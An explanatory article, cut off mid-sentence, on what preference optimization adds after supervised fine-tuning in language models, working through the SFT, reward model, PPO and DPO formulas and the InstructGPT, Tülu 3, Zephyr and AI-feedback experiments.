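# What preference optimization adds after supervised fine-tuning in language models

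## What do the two training stages do, and how is the second one's effect measured?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (roughly a word or part of a word) in a text and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it to predict the tokens of an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This phase, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A base model is a poor assistant, so developers train it further, and all of this later training is called post-training.

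Post-training for chat models usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. Preference optimization comes next. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. OpenAI made this order standard with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Many newer recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer, for example to a maths problem, and assigns the reward.

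It is less clear what preference optimization adds after SFT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) says the preference stage mainly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability. Experiments that compare a model before and after the stage can test this claim.

### One prompt and three kinds of training data

Lambert gives a real example in which two models received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. This is a reasonable continuation of a web page, since web pages do run on like that. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model,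 replied "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

A pretraining example is a stretch of text, and the model learns to predict every token in it. If a page mentions the president in 2006 and then switches to plant varieties, the model learns to predict that switch too.

An SFT example consists of a prompt and the answer that the developers want, which could be the prompt about 2006 and the short reply that Tülu 3 gave. Developers put both into a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the assistant's. The model learns to stop from the marker that ends the answer. The training loss (the number that training reduces) is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the answer's tokens, so the model isn't trained to write users' questions. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the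 answers to about 13,000 prompts. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used about 940,000 prompts, and other language models wrote many of the answers.

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. An invented pair for the same prompt might have "George W. Bush, who was in office until January 2009" as the chosen answer and "In 2006 there was a president of the United States, and that president was George W. Bush" as the rejected one. Both name the right man, so this pair teaches only wording. A pair with Bush as the chosen answer and Bill Clinton as the rejected one would teach a fact. What a set of comparisons teaches depends on which answers it contains and what the judge cared about.

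SFT trains the model to copy a particular answer token by token. Preference optimization works on whole answers and, as Lambert points out, also shows the model what to avoid. We can't separate these effects using the example of the 2006 president, because Tülu 3 405B had gone through SFT, preference optimization and RLVR before it gave that reply, and SFT alone can teach a model to answer briefly and stop.

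### The four formulas

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives that answer to that prompt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write it as a product over the tokens of the answer:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

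Here $y_1$ is the first token of the answer, $y_2$ is the second, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$.

**The SFT loss.** In the notation of Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, SFT minimises

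$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the prompts and answers in the dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The three-token answer above has a loss of $-\log 0.36$, or about 1.02, and the loss shrinks to zero as the answer's probability approaches 1. The formula includes only the example answer, so it doesn't distinguish a good alternative from a terrible one.

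**The reward model loss.** A reward model is a model that gives an answer a score, from which one can predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. Developers usually make it from the SFT model by replacing the last layer, so that the output is a single number instead of token probabilities. They train it on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

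$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), and $r_\phi(x,y)$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the judge prefers it is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, compared with a loss of 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

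A reward model only roughly predicts people's choices. When Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs on labelers whose comparisons it had not seen, it picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. Their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the model had little room to improve.

**The objective for PPO.** Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model to raise the reward model's score on its own answers. Score alone would be a dangerous target, so the objective has a second term:

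$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The prompts $x$ come from a dataset and the answers $y$ from the model in training. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. If the trained model assigns an answer ten times the probability that the reference model does, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 from that answer's reward.

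Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, so if the language model's output moves far from that text, poor answers may score highly. Second, the penalty preserves variety by keeping the language model from converging on a single high-scoring answer.

PPO runs as a loop. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from each score. PPO then adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to make the higher-scoring answers more probable, and the loop repeats with new answers. Answers generated by the model being trained are called on-policy data, while answers from people or other models are off-policy.

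**The DPO loss.** Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with both the separate reward model and the loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact best solution for any reward function $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right)$$

The ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but the equation can also be solved for the reward:

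$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Both answers have the same $Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. What is left, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, is the answer's implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

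DPO puts this quantity where the reward model's score stood in the reward model loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The language model itself serves as the reward model. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability when training began. Fitting these rewards to the comparisons is therefore the same as training the model to write. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it can also fall while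 both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

PPO and DPO therefore optimize the same objective in theory, but they may produce different models because PPO scores new answers throughout training, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models.

### Comparing checkpoints

Researchers can find out what a training stage adds with a stage ablation, which compares the same model with and without that stage on the same tests. This requires saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. Lambert and colleagues released checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage, RLVR, at three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), all trained from Meta's public base models. The DPO score minus the SFT score is the change across the preference stage. At 8 billion parameters, the average score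 over twelve tests rose from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO.

Part of any such difference is due to chance, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are set by a number called the seed. Five SFT runs of the 8-billion model with different seeds had averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so a gain of four points is much larger than the variation between seeds. Three SFT runs of the 70-billion model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a spread of 2.6 points, so its 3.6-point gain from DPO is less certain. However, Lambert and colleagues started DPO from the best of those three runs, which made the comparison harder for DPO.

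The main limit of a stage ablation, more than chance, is that the preference stage brings new prompts, new answers and more training along with its new loss, and the difference in scores combines all their effects. Tülu 3 is a clear example. Its 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 preference pairs, about 107,000 of which came from two prompt collections that SFT had not used. For most pairs, several models wrote answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one. The model therefore saw a lot of new text that a strong model had already filtered, and it might have learned from that text under the ordinary SFT loss too. DPO also took 10 hours on 8 processors, after 6 hours on 32 for SFT, which added about 40% to the computing time.

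Lambert and colleagues chose the mix of preference data that gave the best average on their development tests, and the 64.7 comes from those same tests. They held back a separate set of tests until the end to check how much this had inflated the results.

The ablation still shows whether preference optimization, as developers run it, improves the model. Attributing any improvement to the comparisons themselves requires another control, such as a copy of the SFT model trained further on the chosen answers alone.

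### What the tests measure

Some of the tests rely on a judge, and the others on an answer key or a program. The two kinds can give conflicting results. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that people strongly prefer chat models to the base models they are built from, even though both get similar scores on tests of knowledge such as MMLU.

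MT-Bench, from the same paper, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. In one, the model being tested must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Another language model, called an LLM judge, grades each reply from 1 to 10 in place of a person.

AlpacaEval reports a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which an LLM judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline's answer. In AlpacaEval 1 the baseline is text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. AlpacaEval 2 uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, and its usual score is corrected for answer length. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, since a model can win most of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 1 and lose most of them on AlpacaEval 2.

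Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they showed it two very similar answers and then swapped the order, it kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases. A judge's rating of a maths answer also can't replace checking the result. In 20 trials with maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference solution and 3 times with one.

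The remaining tests need no judge of quality in the forms described here.

| Test | What the model has to do | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects; some need recall, others reasoning | Correct choices |
| PopQA | Answer short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure | Matching answers |
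| TruthfulQA | Handle questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions | Weight on the true options |
| GSM8K | Solve maths word problems at grade-school level | Correct final number |
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics competitions | Correct final answer |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Work through difficult reasoning problems, usually step by step | Correct final answer |
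| DROP | Read a passage and count, compare or calculate from it | Overlap with the reference answer |
| HumanEval | Complete a Python function from its description | Code that passes the tests |
| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs | Prompts with every constraint met |
| TydiQA | Answer questions in a range of very different languages, such as Finnish and Swahili | Overlap with the reference answer |

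Papers can run the same benchmark in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate free-form answers to TruthfulQA, whereas Lambert and colleagues used its multiple-choice version. On HumanEval, Lambert and colleagues gave the model ten attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt passed. Scores also depend on formatting, because a program has to find the final answer in the model's reply before it can mark it. On MATH, a more forgiving method of finding the answer sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. A model's score on a maths test can therefore change by several points without any change in its mathematical ability, which is another reason to compare checkpoints only under identical settings.

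## How much more do people prefer the answers? The InstructGPT experiment

InstructGPT was an early large-scale comparison of the two stages. Ouyang and colleagues trained SFT and PPO versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and asked people which answers they preferred. People preferred the largest PPO model's answers to the largest SFT model's in 73.4% of comparisons. However, the PPO models invented information more often than the SFT models when working from a given text, and PPO lowered scores on several reading and translation tests until OpenAI changed the training objective.

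### How OpenAI trained and compared the models

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. These labelers wrote the example answers for SFT, ranked model answers for the reward model and judged the finished models. The prompts came partly from the labelers and partly from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website.

| Dataset | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What labelers added |
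|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so there were roughly ten times as many preference pairs as prompts. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models, and some came from earlier PPO models.

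A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored answers from models of all three sizes. During PPO, each model wrote 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, with a KL penalty weight of 0.02. For the 175B model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day) and PPO took 60, about twelve times as much. Pretraining had taken far more, at 3,640.

The test set had 3,196 prompts from customers whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. Labelers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ranked the answers to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues calculated how often each model's answer beat the 175B SFT model's answer. They chose that model as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. For the 175B PPO model, this win rate directly measures the change from SFT to PPO.

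### A win rate of 73.4%

GPT-3's own answers did worst. Putting worked examples in the prompt improved them, SFT improved them further, and PPO further still. Ouyang and colleagues plotted the win rates by model size without printing the values, but in the text they report one win rate for InstructGPT, 73.4% (plus or minus 2 points) against "our baseline".

That baseline has to be the 175B SFT model. The paper defines it that way when describing the evaluation, and the other results rule out the alternatives. InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time, well above 73.4%. It beat GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time, which is close. But the paper reports the 73.4% alongside win rates of 26.8% and 29.8% for T0 and FLAN, two versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks. Labelers rated both about level with GPT-3 with worked examples, so they should have won about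 half the time if that were the baseline.

A win rate of 73.4% means odds of $0.734/0.266 = 2.76$, or about 11 wins for every 4 losses. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put such odds on a scale where equal gaps mean equal odds:

$$\text{gap} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.734}{0.266} \approx 176 \text{ points}$$

The margin of error stretches from about 159 to 195 points.

This is a large gain, considering how often labelers disagree. Suppose one answer in every pair is really better and each labeler independently picks it with the same probability. Labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which would imply a probability of about 84%, so even a model with the better answer to every prompt would win only about 84% of comparisons. A model that won 73.4% would have had the better answer to about 85% of the prompts. That estimate is probably too high, since labelers sometimes disagree because two answers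 are about equally good.

Elo can't reliably divide the improvement between SFT and PPO, because the gaps in this experiment don't add up. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 is a gap of about 301 points, and subtracting the 176 for PPO would leave about 125 for SFT. But similar arithmetic gives the wrong answer for T0. InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model and the SFT model's lead over T0 total about 351 points, which predicts that InstructGPT would beat T0 88% of the time. It actually won 79% of the time. InstructGPT also did no better against the prompted GPT-3 (71%, plus or minus 4) than against the SFT model, although labelers ranked the SFT model higher. One likely reason is that almost any competent answer will do on some prompts, so win rates understate large gaps between models. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model is therefore best read as the result of that one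 match-up. The conference version of Ouyang et al. omits the 73.4% but keeps the graph.

The labelers who judged the models had also supplied the training data, so PPO might have trained InstructGPT to suit the tastes of those 40 people. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same two companies, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did, so the gain wasn't peculiar to the original labelers. But both groups came from the same labor market, which makes the result weaker evidence about other kinds of users. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35, and more than 40% were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

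### Was the SFT model a fair baseline?

OpenAI had already used preference data to choose the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes over the example answers. The loss on held-out examples was lowest after the first pass, but they found that further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings, so they picked the SFT checkpoint by its reward model score. An SFT model chosen without comparisons would probably have done worse, so the 73.4% may understate what the preference data contributed in total.

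It also helped PPO that OpenAI selected its final models by human ratings, which reflect human preference more directly than the reward model's score does. At 175B, however, OpenAI had tried only two learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step).

The difference in prompts matters more. All the test prompts came from customers, but only 11% of the SFT prompts did, compared with 80% of the reward model's and all of PPO's. PPO therefore trained the model on far more prompts like those in the test. An SFT model trained on example answers to 31,000 customer prompts might have closed part of the gap, but the paper reports no such model.

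The comparison also does not quite isolate the effect of the PPO stage, because PPO did not start from the baseline. It started from a separate SFT model, trained for only two passes over the example answers with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues tried several starting points and found that the 10% mix did best, but that the choice made little difference to the final model's ratings. The different starting point is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 176-point gap.

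### How much of the improvement over GPT-3 came from PPO?

InstructGPT's best-known results compare it with GPT-3, so they measure the combined effect of SFT and PPO. Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and even preferred the 1.3B version to the 175B GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful.

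OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also included scores for the SFT models, so we can roughly divide the gains between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
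| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| TruthfulQA score | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

SFT produced nearly all of the drop in toxicity and about three quarters of the gain in suitability. The toxicity scores match those in the paper's appendix for the 175B models when told to be polite and respectful. When told to produce "maximally biased and offensive language" instead, GPT-3 scored 0.285, the SFT model 0.256 and InstructGPT 0.400. The preference stage had made the model better at following instructions, including bad ones. OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, and had not trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

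PPO made the model invent information more often. The rate fell from 41.4% in GPT-3 to 7.8% with SFT, then more than doubled to 17.2% in InstructGPT. The paper's own figure of 21% for InstructGPT would make the increase even larger. Both models still invented information less often than GPT-3, which is why the headline result sounds like a success for the whole method.

The measure covers only closed-domain tasks, in which the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the prompt. One of the paper's examples asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The labeler's example answer lists nine ingredients and no amounts. InstructGPT's answer calls for 8 zucchini, a pound of ground beef and a quarter cup of ketchup, amounts that the model made up and that aren't in the recipe. A reader might still find this list more useful, and a hurried judge might prefer it.

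One possible cause is length. The example answers that labelers wrote for their own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer. A model that learns to write short answers has fewer chances to add something false. On a separate toxicity test, the SFT model was the least toxic and the least preferred. Ouyang and colleagues thought this might mean that its answers were very short or degenerate. They did not compare invention rates at equal length, so this explanation is a guess.

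The ranking instructions may also have contributed. Labelers were told to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness when ranking answers for training, but to do the opposite in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on the first set of rankings could learn to give a high score to a useful answer with an invented detail.

Lin, Gao and colleagues reported at NeurIPS 2024 that the usual combination of SFT and reinforcement learning often leads models to state more false facts. They traced part of this to SFT itself, since training a model on unfamiliar knowledge can encourage it to make things up. InstructGPT's SFT models had a low rate of invention on closed-domain tasks, but the prompt already contains the facts in those tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that SFT made the models more reliable when they had to answer from memory.

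**Common misconceptions.** TruthfulQA, which does test answers from memory, gives the opposite result. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed with SFT and more than doubled with PPO. In the appendix, an automatic scorer put this share at 25% for the 175B GPT-3, 27% after SFT and 69% for InstructGPT. The share that were true, whether or not they were informative, was 28% for GPT-3, 52% after SFT and 71% for InstructGPT. SFT had mostly taught the model to avoid false statements by giving answers with little information. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer exaggerated the gains of the PPO models, so the direction of the gains is more reliable than their size.

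The comparisons may also have taught the models to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict the result accurately, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model could then have learned to score hedged answers higher even when the answer is obvious.

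### The alignment tax

The first PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of performance on ordinary tasks caused by training a model to behave as people want. They worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to use models that hadn't been trained this way.

The table shows the 175B models' results on four of these tests. Each prompt included worked examples. In SQuAD v2, the model gets questions about a passage, some of which have no answer in it. In HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. The French-to-English score (BLEU) measures overlap with a human translation. OpenAI named the "PPO with pretraining mix" version InstructGPT.

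| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues described the alignment tax relative to GPT-3, but part of it came from SFT. On HellaSwag, SFT lowered the score by 5 points, and the plain PPO model scored slightly higher than the SFT model. In translation, SFT lowered the score by almost 5 points and PPO by another 8.5. PPO caused most of the loss on SQuAD, where it lowered the score by 14 points, and all of the loss on DROP.

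Without worked examples in the prompt, by contrast, most of the decline on DROP occurred during SFT, before the preference stage. GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the plain PPO model 13.1. Training the model to answer requests in a certain way may have made it less suited to a test that expects a few exact words.

PPO also lowered scores much more at 175B than at the smaller sizes. On SQuAD with worked examples, the plain PPO model scored 1.6 points below the SFT model at 6B and 1.5 points above it at 1.3B. In translation, it scored about 2 points below the SFT model at 6B and 3 points below at 1.3B. These are single models with different learning rates, so it would be risky to infer that larger models always lose more.

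**Mixing in pretraining.** OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, keeps training the model on ordinary text during PPO. It adds a third term to the PPO objective, after the reward and the KL penalty:

$$+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}$, and the term grows as the model assigns that text a higher probability. At each step, the training program calculates one adjustment that would raise the reward and another that would improve the prediction of pretraining text, then applies their weighted sum. The weight $\gamma$ was 27.8, and the model trained on eight pretraining examples for every answer it wrote. This doubled the training time.

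The mix worked well on most of the tests in the table. The SQuAD score returned to GPT-3's level, and the HellaSwag score rose above it. On translation and on DROP with worked examples, the mix closed about three quarters of the gap between plain PPO and GPT-3. It helped less on DROP without worked examples, where the score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, close to the SFT model's 15.8 but far below GPT-3's 27.5.

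Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, increasing the KL penalty, on the 1.3B model with GPT-3 itself as the reference model. Even at a weight of 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, performance on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A plausible reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customer prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts rarely use, such as translating French. Pretraining text draws on a much wider range of abilities.

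Labelers liked the models about equally with and without the extra pretraining, so it doesn't explain the 73.4% win rate. But it complicates benchmark comparisons between InstructGPT and the SFT model. For example, InstructGPT's 8-point lead on HellaSwag can't all be credited to human preferences, because the plain PPO model, which lacked the extra pretraining, led by only 2 points.

Even with pretraining text mixed in, the 1.3B model's scores on SQuAD and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them when Ouyang and colleagues trained it for twice as long. Mixing in that text also seems to have undone some of PPO's gains at that size. On TruthfulQA, the automatic scorer rated 52% of the plain PPO model's answers as both true and informative, but only 29% with the mix, close to the SFT model's 27%. When people rated the answers instead, the 1.3B model with the mix did slightly worse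 than GPT-3.

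## Does the gain come from the comparisons or only from more training?

InstructGPT's PPO stage added new prompts and much more training as well as comparisons, so its win rate doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons. A better test compares preference optimization with more SFT on the chosen answers from the same pairs. Both models train on the same prompts and chosen answers, but only the preference-optimized model trains on the rejected ones.

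Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Zephyr*, using a chat model of the same name with 7 billion parameters. They found that more SFT made the model worse, while DPO raised one of its two chat scores and barely changed the other. Later experiments suggest that comparisons can teach a model things it wouldn't learn from the chosen answers alone, although better example answers sometimes work just as well.

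### Zephyr's four training runs

The team ran SFT on Mistral 7B with about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models and GPT-4's ratings of every answer. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three.

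Tunstall and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass over the data in each stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% (± 1.63) |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.65% (± 1.23) |
| SFT, then SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.54% (± 1.44) |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% (± 1.22) |

In Zephyr's experiments, DPO beat the extra SFT by 0.81 points on MT-Bench and by 7.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval difference is about four standard errors, and the error margins match the standard error expected with its 805 prompts. More training on good answers therefore can't explain the result.

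DPO's gain is smaller when measured against plain SFT. Tunstall and colleagues describe a large increase from DPO on both tests, but on AlpacaEval the model gained only 0.42 points over SFT, which is about three of the 805 prompts and well within the margin of error. They also write that the extra SFT had no impact, although it lowered both scores.

Zephyr's MT-Bench gain over SFT, 0.36 points, is reported without a margin of error. As a rough comparison, *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports a score of 6.84, plus or minus 0.07, for Mistral's own chat model. Zephyr's gain is about five times that margin. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and such a small margin probably reflects repeated runs on the same questions, so the gain might differ on other questions.

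The Zephyr model that Hugging Face released had three passes of DPO instead of one and scored higher, with 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval. It leads the SFT model on AlpacaEval by 5 points, or about three standard errors, so the gain is probably real. However, the paper has no matching model with three extra passes of SFT. The team also compared different numbers of passes by their MT-Bench scores, which tends to inflate the best model's score.

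After one pass of DPO, the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, which usually means that a model has begun to overfit. More passes still improved the chat scores if SFT had lasted only one pass, but they made the model worse after longer SFT.

According to Hugging Face's model card for Zephyr, the model correctly ranked 78% of pairs outside the training set, but its average loss on them was 0.75, higher than the 0.69 of a model that has had no DPO. A few confident mistakes can cause this. For example, a pair has a loss of 4.02 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is 4 points higher than the chosen answer's. Zephyr had overfitted by this measure, but the measure did not reliably predict how well it would chat.

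Tunstall and colleagues also credit DPO with better scores on academic tests such as MMLU. But on these tests they compare Zephyr only with other developers' models, which had different training data and often a different base model. They give no scores for their own SFT model, so these results can't show what DPO added.

The extra-SFT run isn't a perfect control either. Zephyr's SFT used a peak learning rate 40 times as high as its DPO did. If the extra SFT kept that rate, a lower rate might have hurt the model less.

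In an earlier experiment of the same kind, Rafailov and colleagues further trained a model that could already summarize Reddit posts on the summaries that people preferred, but it did not improve significantly. When they trained the model with DPO, GPT-4 rated its summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time.

### Would better example answers do as well?

Another possible explanation for Zephyr's gain is that the preference stage made up for mediocre example answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers, while the stronger GPT-4 rated the answers for DPO. The extra-SFT run doesn't rule this out, because its answers came from a mix of models, including weaker ones, and not from GPT-4 alone.

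Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on several base models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They took their prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They trained each model with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on the rest, using GPT-4 as the judge. For most base models, this gave an AlpacaEval win rate more than 10 points higher than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.

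But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and judged the pairs, DPO added little or nothing, even though GPT-4 was also the judge on AlpacaEval, which should have favored the models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers are around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on comparisons between the student's own answers improves the student, but copying the teacher works better because the student's pairs contain hardly any excellent answers to reinforce.

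Sharma and colleagues warn against applying this result to human feedback. People who write thousands of example answers may not put much effort into each one, but they can still recognize a detailed answer. That fits InstructGPT, whose labelers wrote very short answers to their own prompts. Zephyr is closer to the case Sharma and colleagues studied, so SFT on GPT-4's answers might have given it much of the same improvement.

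### How the rejected answer changes training

The DPO gradient shows what a preference pair adds to its chosen answer. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way to lower the loss. Rafailov and colleagues derive

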